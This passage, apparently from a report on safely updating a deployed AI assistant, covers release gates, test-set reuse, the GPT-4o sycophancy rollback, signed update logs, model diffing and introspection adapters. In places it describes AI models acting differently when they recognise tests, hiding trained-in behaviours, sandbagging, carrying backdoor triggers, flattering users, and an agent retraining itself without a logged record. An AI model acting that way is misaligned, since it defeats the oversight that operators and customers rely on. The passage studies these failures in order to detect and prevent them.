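The protected measures need separate tests because a better average can hide serious losses. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters made by further training the open model Qwen3.5-397B, mainly for legal, tax and journalistic work. Its average over 24 benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9 and its robustness score from 66.7 to 60.3. About a third of the rise in the average came from a 45.8-point gain on one benchmark, political neutrality. A law firm might accept the losses in coding and robustness, but it would need to see the separate scores to know about them.

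An average can also hide losses on individual test items. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that improve themselves by editing a document of instructions. The usual gate keeps any edit that raises the average score. Across four models and five benchmarks, the edits that passed this gate made the agent fail between 2.4% and 45.6% of the items it could already solve.

SAGE instead counts wins, the items that only the new version solves, and losses, the items that only the old version solves. If the two versions were equally good, each of these items would be equally likely to be a win or a loss. Five wins and three losses raise the average, but chance alone would produce at least five wins out of eight 36% of the time, and eight out of eight only 0.4% of the time. SAGE accepts an edit only if luck is an unlikely explanation for its wins, and it can count a loss more heavily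 than a win. It eliminated broken items in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and its final agents scored 8.73 points higher on average than those that used the usual gate.

Other evidence favours specific tests over general impressions. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, groups tests by the risks of a particular deployment and finds regressions that overall scores miss. The proposal is for businesses that rent a model from a provider, which may change the model without changing its version name. Such a business would need to run its gate even in weeks when it had changed nothing itself. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), removing the archive of regression tests from a gate raised the rate of harmful updates from 3.6% to 8.1%. Letting a language model judge the updates instead raised it to 9.4%.

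### How small losses add up

Permitted losses add up, as weekly divergence limits do, if the gate always compares the candidate with the latest version. If each weekly update may lose half a point on refusals, 52 updates can lose 26 points even though each one passes.

Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual loss of effectiveness that can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in software updates in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting companies deploy changes under a plan the agency had approved in advance. They simulated software that classifies patients, and measured its sensitivity (the share of sick people it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people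 it clears). An update passed if it improved at least one of these and lost no more than 5 points on the other.

In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the two measures switched roles with each proposal. Each proposal satisfied the rule on its own, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the sensitivity of the version in use at the end. Specificity was almost the same.

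| Approval policy | What it compares the update with | After steady decline | After alternating improvement and decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | Nothing, since it never updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing, since it accepts everything | Useless classifier | 71.1% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
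| BABR | Every version approved so far | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the latest version let sensitivity fall by 7 points over about nine approved updates. Comparing only with the original avoided that, but it did badly in the second simulation because an update could lose most of the earlier improvements and still pass. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a system's success rate rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. A test that always compares with the first version and allows a 5-point drop would approve the last one. Ma and Wu replace the reference with a newly accepted version only when the test shows that the new version is at least as good.

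Feng and colleagues designed two policies, BAC and BABR, to control errors. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals, meaning approvals of updates that are unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved version. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 time steps. The software compares a candidate with the oldest approved version first, then with each later one, and stops at the first failure. Each candidate's tests use part of the error allowance, and that part becomes available again once the tests fall outside the window. With an unlimited window, the allowance would eventually run out and the policy could approve almost nothing more.

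BABR limits bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements, so a developer who keeps producing clear gains can do more testing. Both BABR and BAC are slower than simpler policies when updates are good. When every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% with BAC, 75.7% with BABR, 77.1% with Reset and 79.0% with blind approval.

These guarantees assume that the patients, or the shop's customers, stay broadly the same. In a simulation where the ranking of old and new versions kept changing, BAC approved updates that were better only at the time of the test. The final version had a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original would have reached 77.3%.

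*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this by letting the software decline to answer and counting each refusal as a fixed loss. The shop's assistant could decline by passing the customer to a member of staff. The method runs several approval policies side by side and gives more weight to those with smaller recent losses. If the population changes by a limited amount at each step, the average loss stays below that fixed loss plus a margin. In simulations, the software declined more often when sudden shifts made new versions unreliable, and the method approved updates quickly when conditions were stable.

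When a model that predicted deaths in hospital was left unchanged, its average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years of intensive-care records. Feng's method kept the average over the whole period at about 0.08. Blind approval did slightly better, at 0.075, but only because the updates in that dataset happened to be good. Feng's method needs the correct answer for a sample of cases at every step. A hospital eventually learns which patients died, but the shop would have to pay staff to decide which answers were right.

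### How many items a test needs

Suppose every item gives each version a score between 0 and 1, so the difference between new and old lies between −1 and 1. Let $\bar{D}$ be the average difference over $n$ independent items and $\mu$ the true average over all such items. By Hoeffding's inequality,

$$P(\bar{D} - \mu \ge r) \le e^{-nr^2/2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error rate $a$ gives

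$$n = \frac{2 \ln(1/a)}{r^2}.$$

To detect a change of 0.02 with a 5% chance of error, the shop needs $2 \ln(20)/0.02^2$, or about 15,000 items. But over 52 such tests, the shop would probably approve a few bad updates if many of the candidates were bad. To keep the chance of any false approval in the year below 5%, it can divide the error equally among the updates. Each test then has $a = 0.05/52$ and needs about 34,700 items.

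Even 34,700 items a week is a minimum. If an update's true gain is 0.02, the observed gain will fall below 0.02 about half the time, and the gate will then be unable to rule out zero gain. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) shows that four times as many items are enough for a good update to pass reliably. The shop would then need about 139,000 items a week, nearly three times its weekly conversations. Even with 34,700, a person who took 30 seconds to compare each pair of answers would need 289 hours. The shop would therefore have to score most items automatically, accept a larger margin, or release updates less often.

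### Gates that reject everything

A gate with too few test items blocks bad updates but may also block every good one. Ma and Wu calculate that with three comparisons and a margin of 5 points, a gate based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 4,229 pairs of results per comparison. It needs that many even if the two versions behave identically on every item, because the inequality allows for the worst possible spread of differences.

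Real versions usually agree on most items, which can let a gate test fewer of them. Suppose the assistant's new version gets every tested item right that the old one did. If its true failure rate on such items were 2%, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ of them would be $0.98^n$, which falls below $0.05/52$ at $n = 344$. So 344 pairs without a loss can be enough where Hoeffding's inequality required 34,700. Ma and Wu use a standard method based on the same idea that also allows for some wins and losses, and it reduces the pairs they need from 4,229 to 117 when the versions never disagree. These savings apply to showing that an old skill is intact, and proving a small gain can still take many more items.

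The two gates were compared on 256 proposed updates in a simulation of a robot that learns to push objects. With 2,000 trial runs per update, the gate based on Hoeffding's inequality approved none of the updates and the gate based on disagreements approved 81. With 20,000 runs per update, the first still approved none and the second approved 229. Neither gate approved an update that broke the requirements.

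In a further experiment, again with 2,000 runs per update, each decision affected later proposals. At the end, the robot that never learned succeeded 31.4% of the time and the one with the better gate 59.6%. A robot that had no gate but mixed old examples into its training reached 100%, while one with neither succeeded 28.1% of the time. Good training therefore helped this robot more than testing did, although an operator couldn't have known in advance that the training would work so well.

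In SAGE's experiments, a stricter gate improved the final result, probably because so many of the proposed edits were harmful. Where most updates are good, a strict gate mainly delays them. Ma and Wu suggest measuring this by counting the rounds in which one or more candidates met the requirements but the gate adopted none of them. Their better gate missed 60.4% of its opportunities. If an operator reported only how many bad updates its gate stopped, a gate that approved nothing would get a perfect score.

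### Why a test set wears out

A developer may reuse the same test set every week because new items are expensive. This leaks information about the test into the updates, even if nobody on the team ever sees the questions. Each result reveals a little about which changes score well. If the team builds on changes that passed and drops those that failed, it will gradually collect changes that suit those items by chance.

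*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) measured how unreliable a release gate can become when a developer reuses test data. The simulated developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer adjusted irrelevant parts of the model, tested 50 versions on the same 100 cases, and learned only whether each one had passed. Each test had a 10% error rate, and the gate approved at least one inferior version 75% of the time. The study also tracked AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. By the end, the gate reported that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

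Releasing only pass or fail at least makes the leak countable. After 52 weeks of yes-or-no results, there are $2^{52} - 1$ different tests that the developer might have reached, depending on the earlier answers. If the shop divides its 5% error among all of them, Hoeffding's inequality requires

$$n = \frac{2 \ln(2^{52}/0.05)}{0.02^2} \approx 195{,}000$$

items. That is far more than the 34,700 for one fresh test, but 52 fresh tests would use 1.8 million items altogether. Reusing one large, secret test set can therefore be cheaper, as long as the shop corrects for it and customers' questions don't change much during the year.

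Feng and colleagues also make the correction for repeated testing less conservative. When a version passes, their procedures transfer its share of the error allowance to later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive versions, which makes many of the possible tests nearly redundant. In a second simulation with 800 cases and 15 proposed updates, most of them good, the standard correction approved two updates on average and the best new procedure approved 5.5. The final models had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. SAGE reuses its validation items without such a correction, so its error rate holds for each comparison but not for a whole series of edits.

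### Evidence-Governed Evolution

Lonkar combines several of these safeguards in a framework called Evidence-Governed Evolution, published in November 2026 for agents that propose changes to themselves. Its gate compares each proposed version with the current version on the stated goal and with a fixed reference version on the protected measures. Each proposed version must also meet conditions that no score can outweigh, such as limits on which tools the agent may use.

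The number of future updates is unknown, so the framework gives the $j$-th test a share of the error allowance proportional to $1/j^2$. The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, so testing can continue indefinitely while the chance of ever approving a bad update stays below 5%. The test count $j$ never restarts, even after a rejection. Later tests need more items because their shares of the allowance are smaller.

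A fixed reference eventually becomes outdated. Before replacing it, the operator must run a bridge test, which checks that the new reference is at most a set amount worse than the old one. If $\epsilon$ is the margin for ordinary updates and $\rho_k$ the loss allowed at the $k$-th replacement, then after $K$ replacements the total loss since the first reference is at most

$$\epsilon + \rho_1 + \dots + \rho_K.$$

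Suppose the shop sets each of these to half a point and replaces its reference at the end of every quarter. In the last quarter of the year, after three replacements, the assistant can be at most 2 points worse than the original, instead of 26.

The framework also corrects for biased scoring. If an operator uses a language model to score answers, that model may overrate a new version because of its style. Lonkar therefore uses a more reliable procedure, such as a panel of people, to score a separate sample of items. The gate uses that sample to estimate how much the usual scores overrate the new version, adds a margin for uncertainty, and subtracts the total.

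Lonkar tested the framework only in simulation, not with a real agent. Each of the 3,000 runs had ten candidate updates, which were equally likely to be helpful or harmful. When the usual scores overrated new versions by 0.25, a gate without the correction approved at least one harmful update in 2,997 runs. The corrected gate approved no harmful updates, but with 5,000 items in each sample, it approved only 53% to 76% of the helpful ones. In another test, the sample used for the correction showed an overrating of 0.05 when the true figure was 0.25, and the gate approved a harmful update in every run.

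The amount of testing required may be the larger obstacle. With three measures to check, detecting an effect that clears its threshold by 0.10 takes 84,564 items per measure for the first candidate and 231,929 for the hundredth. For the first candidate, people would have to score 67,651 of those using the more reliable method, which would take 564 hours at 30 seconds each. These figures are conservative, and methods that use the agreement between versions could probably lower them, but the shop couldn't run this gate every week in its current form.

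### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, went through automated tests, expert testing and a trial with users before its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using customer feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings and penalised it for thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

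Results from the automated tests, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, were generally good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it.

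Some of the expert testers noticed that the model felt "slightly off", though their concerns were more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and launched the update because users had responded well. The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended and changed its standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

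A larger trial would probably not have prevented this, because the A/B test measured the same kind of ratings that the update had trained the model to earn. A gate needs some measures that training did not optimise. If the shop trains its assistant on satisfaction ratings, its gate should check refunds against the written policy.

OpenAI afterwards began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. It planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to describe known limitations even when an update seems minor.

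Giving testers' impressions this much influence conflicts with fixing every requirement in advance, but the shop could do both. If an experienced employee thinks a new version sounds wrong, the shop can hold it back, write a test for the suspected problem, and run that test on fresh items.

### Rare failures and recognised tests

An operator can check its gate by deliberately submitting bad updates and seeing whether the gate stops them. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) did this with systems that handle customer-service and IT tickets. Removing key safety constraints lowered the share of policy-compliant answers by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate stopped both versions. It also stopped subtler changes that lowered this share by 8 and 2 points. Each test had 60 items, so a 2-point drop is about one ticket. A gate that sensitive would probably stop many harmless updates too.

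Rare failures are harder to plant in realistic numbers. Suppose an update makes the assistant reveal another customer's address in one conversation out of 10,000. This lowers its average score by at most 0.0001, which is smaller than any practical margin, but in 50,000 conversations a week it would happen about five times. To be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 100,000, the shop would need about 300,000 test conversations without a case. Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for such failures. Here the shop could stop the assistant from reading any address except the current customer's, a protection that doesn't depend on testing.

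A gate also relies on the assistant behaving the same way in tests as it does with customers. Advanced models often recognise tests, for instance from artificial names or unusually neat problems. Suppose the assistant grants improper refunds in 10% of real conversations but only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If the old version recognises 20% of the test items, its measured rate is

$$0.2 \times 2\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 8.4\%.$$

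If the new version recognises 90% of them, its measured rate is 2.8%, and the gate records a large improvement even though customers get as many improper refunds as before.

Fresh items and larger samples don't fix this error, because it comes from how the assistant behaves during tests. The shop should keep test conversations out of its weekly training batch, so that the assistant doesn't learn to recognise them, and build its tests from real requests. It should also check a sample of real conversations after each release. In this example, the shop would find improper refunds in about 10% of those conversations, compared with 2.8% in the test, and would know that the test no longer measured how the assistant treats customers.

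## Recording updates and comparing model versions

Even a good gate will sometimes pass a bad update. To work out what the update changed, an investigator needs a record of how the shop made each version of the assistant and a way to compare versions.

### What an update log should contain

The log should let an outsider rebuild an update, or at least find everything that went into it. An entry for the assistant's week 14 might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

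```
version:           assistant-w14 (replaces assistant-w13)
trained from:      base model 1.0           sha256 4be1...90c7
data used:         48,088 conversations     sha256 a27f...1d38
data filtered out: 1,912 conversations      sha256 0c95...b6e2
training code:     commit 7d3e91a           sha256 e810...44fa
settings:          adapter rank 8, learning rate 0.0001, one pass
hardware:          8 GPUs of one type, driver version recorded
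random seeds:      data order 5121, adapter start 88
memory and instructions: commit 19c0b7e
tests against reference version w00, in percentage points:
  delivery questions resolved  +3.2, at least +1.2 (required +1.0)
  refusals                     -0.1, at worst -0.4 (allowed -0.5)
  receipt checks                0.0, at worst -0.3 (allowed -0.5)
  warranty advice              +0.2, at worst -0.2 (allowed -0.5)
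approved by:       R. Okafor, support manager
released:          2026-04-06 06:00 UTC
adapter file:      sha256 73d0...5ac9
previous entry:    sha256 f16b...2e80
signature:         (computed from everything above)
```

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that is practically impossible to forge. Changing one letter of a file gives a completely different value, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An investigator who finds an adapter on the shop's server can therefore compute its hash and look up the matching entry.

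The entry names two earlier versions because both affected the result. Training started from the base model, and the week 13 assistant wrote the answers in the training conversations.

Each of the two data hashes identifies a list that holds a hash of each conversation instead of its text. This lets the shop show the lists to outsiders while keeping the conversations private. But anyone with a list could hash a short message such as "yes please" and look for a match. To prevent this, the shop should add a long random number to each conversation before hashing it, and store that number with the private text. It should also record which version answered each customer, or nobody will be able to connect a complaint to an entry.

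### What signatures and append-only logs prove

A signer combines a log entry with a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the entry has changed. Model signing tools apply this method to model files by hashing every file and signing the list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation released such a tool in 2025. A company that downloads a signed model can confirm that it received the files the developer signed.

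The shop holds the secret key, so it could still rewrite an old entry and sign it again. An append-only log makes this detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new one. If $H$ is the hash function, the hash of entry $k$ is

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, \text{entry}_k).$$

Changing week 14's entry would change $h_{14}$ and every later hash. The shop could recompute them all, so an outsider can detect the change only if they already have a copy of the original $h_{14}$ or a later hash. Sending each week's hash to an auditor would be enough. With 52 entries a year, the auditor can check the whole chain in seconds. The public logs of website certificates are far larger and arrange their hashes in a tree, so proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes only about 20 hashes. The shop could also keep two logs and show one to its regulator and the other to its customers,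 but they would find out if they compared hashes.

A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved this exact text, and the chain shows that nobody has altered it since. Neither shows that the entry is true, that the update was good, or that customers are talking to the version in the log. If a manager signs an entry reporting a test that was never run, every later check will still succeed. An agent that retrains the model on its own, as in Irregular's experiment, might leave no entry. To detect the change, someone with access to the servers would have to compare the new weights' hash with those in the log and find no match.

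### Repeating the training

An auditor could test whether an entry is true by repeating the training and comparing the result. But the same data, code and seeds don't always produce the same weights, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the rounded result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 is rounded down to 1,000 after each step. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order on each run. These small rounding differences grow over many training steps, and even one changed digit gives the adapter a different hash.

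Training software can often force a fixed order, but this usually slows training and works only on the same hardware and software versions. If the order can't be fixed, the auditor can repeat the training several times and compare behaviour. If five repeats grant improper refunds in 2.0% to 2.6% of test conversations and the released version does so in 9%, the logged data and settings probably did not produce it. This comparison is weaker when results vary a lot between runs, as Cao and colleagues' results did between seeds. It would also miss a backdoor that the test conversations don't trigger.

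Repeating the training also requires the original data. This takes little space, since a week's 25 million tokens take up about 100 megabytes, or 5 gigabytes a year. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes a small network that can grow new parts while in use and stores its experience alongside each version, so that versions are reproducible.

Privacy is a harder problem because EU law, among others, gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, with some exceptions. If customers have one conversation in 1,000 deleted, a typical weekly batch loses about 50, and nobody can exactly repeat the training on that batch. The log stays intact because the shop can delete a conversation and its random number but keep the hash, which reveals nothing useful without that number. But whatever the adapter learned from the deleted conversation remains until the shop retrains or retires the adapter.

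The best compromise is probably to have an auditor repeat the training within days of each release, before most deletion requests arrive, and sign the result. The shop could then delete all the conversations after a fixed period and keep the hashes, the saved versions and the auditor's report. A later investigator would have to trust the auditor about data that no longer exists.

### Why a diff of weights is unreadable

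A diff of the assistant's text memory shows which sentence changed. A diff of two adapters shows 65,536 pairs of numbers for a single layer, in lines such as "−0.0031 became −0.0029". No line means much by itself, because the effect of one weight depends on all the others. Even the size of the diff can mislead. If someone doubles every number in an adapter's grid $B$ and halves every number in $A$, the file looks completely different, but

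$$(2B)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A\right) = BA,$$

so the model behaves as it did before.

Software can condense such a diff. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes Watch the Weights, a method that finds the directions in which an update changes each layer's output most strongly. The method doesn't translate those directions into words. To learn what an update did, researchers instead compare how the two versions behave or what happens inside them as they run.

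### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The simplest replacement for a weight diff is a list of differences in behaviour. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, produce one in four steps:

1. Both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers.
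3. Software groups similar differences, and a model describes each group in a sentence, such as "the new version uses more tables".
4. A model checks each sentence against answers to 500 new prompts, counting how often the difference appears and how often it points to the right version.

The method needs no access to the weights, so a customer or regulator could use it. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

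They also tested the method on models with known changes. It correctly detected that a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although such advice appeared in responses to only 3.4% of the test prompts. It also found that this version's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. But it failed on a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained to assume that its user is a woman. It found only side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers, because the assumption never showed in the model's answers to the test prompts.

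The choice of prompts therefore determines what the diff can contain. The shop should write its own set of prompts, covering refunds, recalls and dangerous requests, and run it on every version so that an outsider can compare the versions from any two weeks.

### Comparing what happens inside two versions

An update may also leave traces that don't show in ordinary answers. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for them in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each text's first five tokens, they subtracted the old middle-layer activations from the new ones, then averaged the differences at each position across texts. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a consistent difference must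 be something the new model carries into other subjects.

To interpret this average, they first inserted it into the model in place of a word's activations and recorded which words the model then predicted. A model trained on false tips about baking cakes predicted words such as "culinary". They also added an enlarged copy of the average to the activations while the model wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the same model wrote about a cake-baking method.

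An AI agent then used these clues to guess what each of 33 test models had been trained for. Twenty had learned false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The agent asked each model and its original version five questions, and identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the clues did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the clues also got most of the details right in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

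A different family of methods splits the models' internal activity into features and compares those. A crosscoder learns one list of features for both versions and gives each feature $i$ a direction in each, $d_i^{\text{old}}$ and $d_i^{\text{new}}$. The ratio

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

is 0.5 for a feature that is equally strong in both versions, and close to 0 for one that exists only in the new version. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small updates, because they learn to reproduce all of the activity and the two versions share most of it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the list for features that may differ and train those to predict the difference between the versions.

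They counted a success when changing the strength of one of the three most lopsided features changed the model's behaviour as expected, and the texts that activated that feature most strongly matched the training. Their method succeeded on all ten narrowly trained models, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder. When they compared a model with an identical copy, every ratio stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference. In the misaligned models, it also found a feature that controlled refusals. Weakening this feature made the models answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

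The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes to turn such findings into a routine check. If researchers knew, say, which 50 features produce refusals, they could inspect those features after every batch of updates and perhaps notice damage before it showed in the model's answers. The initiative describes this as a research gap because current methods are mostly used on models that don't change. Choosing the right features would also be difficult. Cao and colleagues' weakened models still represented harmful requests as harmful internally, so a check of only those representations would have passed every model.

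Feature comparisons can also show apparent differences between models that come from how the crosscoder was trained, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Even a real difference may reflect the texts used for the comparison rather than the update. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a remedy called stage-wise diffing, which adjusts a list of features in steps, changing the model and the data separately to see which one alters each feature. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, this requires both versions of the model and the data used to train them. This gives the shop another reason to keep its data for a while.

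### Training a model to describe its own update

It would be easier to ask the new version what it has learned. Models are bad at answering this, but training can improve them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,760 small adapters, each of which taught a model to bring up one topic, such as basketball, only after a secret code. The researchers then trained a further adapter on 4,660 of these cases. Adding it to a changed model was meant to make the model name its topic when asked what it had been trained on.

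On the 100 remaining cases, the descriptions scored up to 4.8 out of 5, while answers from asking the changed model scored about 1.2. The questions did not include the secret code, so the method found behaviour that ordinary testing would probably miss. But a version trained to report the codes themselves got none of 100 right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise a code without containing any easy way to recover it, much as a program can check a password using only its hash. An adapter trained to report topics was also nearly useless at summarising news stories that a model had learned.

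*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter on hundreds of modified copies of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, covering many kinds of behaviour. The adapter was then tested on 56 models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to disclose them. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. On another model, trained to exploit 52 known flaws in a scoring system, the adapter revealed 16 of the behaviours but never the aim behind them.

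Shenoy and colleagues also report many false alarms. Two models that deliberately did badly on tests admitted to something of the kind in 33.0% of their answers, but models that had not done so also claimed it in 15.8% of theirs. If the shop used this method, it should treat each description as a lead to test. It would need to build the adapter only once for its base model, and could then apply it every week with little extra work.

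Results are much worse when the reader must handle any kind of update. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, trained a 14-billion-weight model to describe facts and behaviours from an update's weights, and to report no change when given an empty or random update. With 100 attempts at each unseen update, it produced at least one correct description for 16% of the behaviours and 2% of the facts, but an investigator wouldn't know which of the 100 descriptions to believe.

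### Do these methods work on ordinary updates?

Most of these test models learned one thing from data about one subject, whereas the shop's weekly batch covers everything customers ask about. This difference matters because the traces that Minder and colleagues found seem to come from training on uniform data. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by making cake-related words more likely in any text. Removing the trace made the models worse at predicting the training documents, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

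Minder and colleagues then mixed unrelated web text into the 40,000 documents used to teach a false fact. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts made the traces much fainter, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. Some models also learned the false fact less well. But when the team added ordinary chats to the data that causes emergent misalignment, the traces weakened and the models remained misaligned, so mixing can make an update harder to read without making it safer.

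Broader training left even weaker traces. The team compared three models before and after chat training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and found little or no trace of it. Models adapted to a field such as medical images or food showed faint traces. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that feature comparisons did find interpretable differences after chat training. Feature comparisons are therefore more promising for the shop, though a list of features is still far from a full account of an update.

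*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) later recovered part of the lost signal by comparing the scores that two versions give to every possible next token. The method lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position in ordinary web text, then counts which tokens appear on the most lists. A model trained on text about cakes might give "cake" a higher score everywhere without ever writing the word. The method revealed more than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, up to two unrelated texts for each training document. In models with many planted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases. For a model trained on both cake baking and code comments, it produced a separate group of words for each subject.

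The kind of data mixed in seems to matter too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that adding chat data only partly removes the traces, and that it made them easier to detect in the cake-baking models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns activation differences into sentences. The method identified the secret word in most of the guessing-game models, but it too was tested on narrowly trained models.

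If an attacker planted 250 examples among the shop's 50,000 conversations, there would be 199 ordinary conversations for each planted one, about a hundred times the dilution in Kocher and colleagues' hardest test. A clean diff would therefore be weak evidence that the batch was harmless. The shop might do better with a narrower comparison. If it suspected the refund conversations, it could train a separate adapter on those alone and check that adapter for traces of planted examples.

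### What investigators can find out after an incident

Suppose that in week 30 the assistant tells a customer to keep using a heater that the manufacturer has recalled. The conversation record identifies the version that answered, and the shop can give the same input to older versions to find when the fault began. If the fault has persisted since it first appeared, the shop can halve the range of possible updates with each version it tests, so it needs to test about five of the 30. It should ask each version the question many times, because answers vary. If a faulty version gives the bad answer 10% of the time, 50 attempts will miss the fault about 0.5% of the time. The shop can also combine the new adapter with the old memory, and the old adapter with the new memory, to see which change caused the fault.

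| Question | What logs and diffs can establish |
| --- | --- |
| Which version gave the advice, and when did the fault begin? | Both, if the shop saved every version and the full input |
| Who approved the update, and had it passed its tests? | The name and the recorded results, though only rerunning the tests shows that the results were real |
| Did the update cause the fault? | Whether the base model gives the same advice without it; if not, the update was needed for the fault, but the original training may have contributed |
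| What else did the update change? | Differences that show on the chosen prompts, plus uncertain clues from inside the model |
| Which conversations taught it? | A list of 48,088 candidates, which data attribution may help to rank |
| Does a secret phrase trigger other behaviour? | Almost nothing, unless someone finds the phrase |
| Did anyone intend it? | Which accounts supplied the data and who approved it, but not why |

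An experiment is more reliable than any record for finding which conversations caused the bad advice. The shop could retrain the first faulty adapter without the conversations about recalls and see whether the bad advice disappears, using several seeds so that a lucky run doesn't mislead it. It can do this only if it still has the rest of that week's data.

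## Releasing updates in stages and undoing them

A bad update does less harm, and leaves less to investigate, if it reaches only a few users. An operator can first run a new version without showing users its answers, then release it to a small share of them and expand the release while the results stay good. If the results turn bad, the operator goes back to an earlier version.

### Running a new version out of sight

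In a shadow deployment, the new version receives the same requests as the current one, and software records its answers without acting on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk clinical uses, because staff can check the answers without endangering patients. If the shop's new assistant can issue refunds, it needs simulated tools during the shadow deployment so that it doesn't issue real ones. Staff can't learn how customers would have replied to the new version, because customers only see the current version's answers.

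Replaying old conversations gives a similar preview in less time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut conversations off after a user's message, had a new model write the next answer, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared these forecasts with the real rates. Where a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13.

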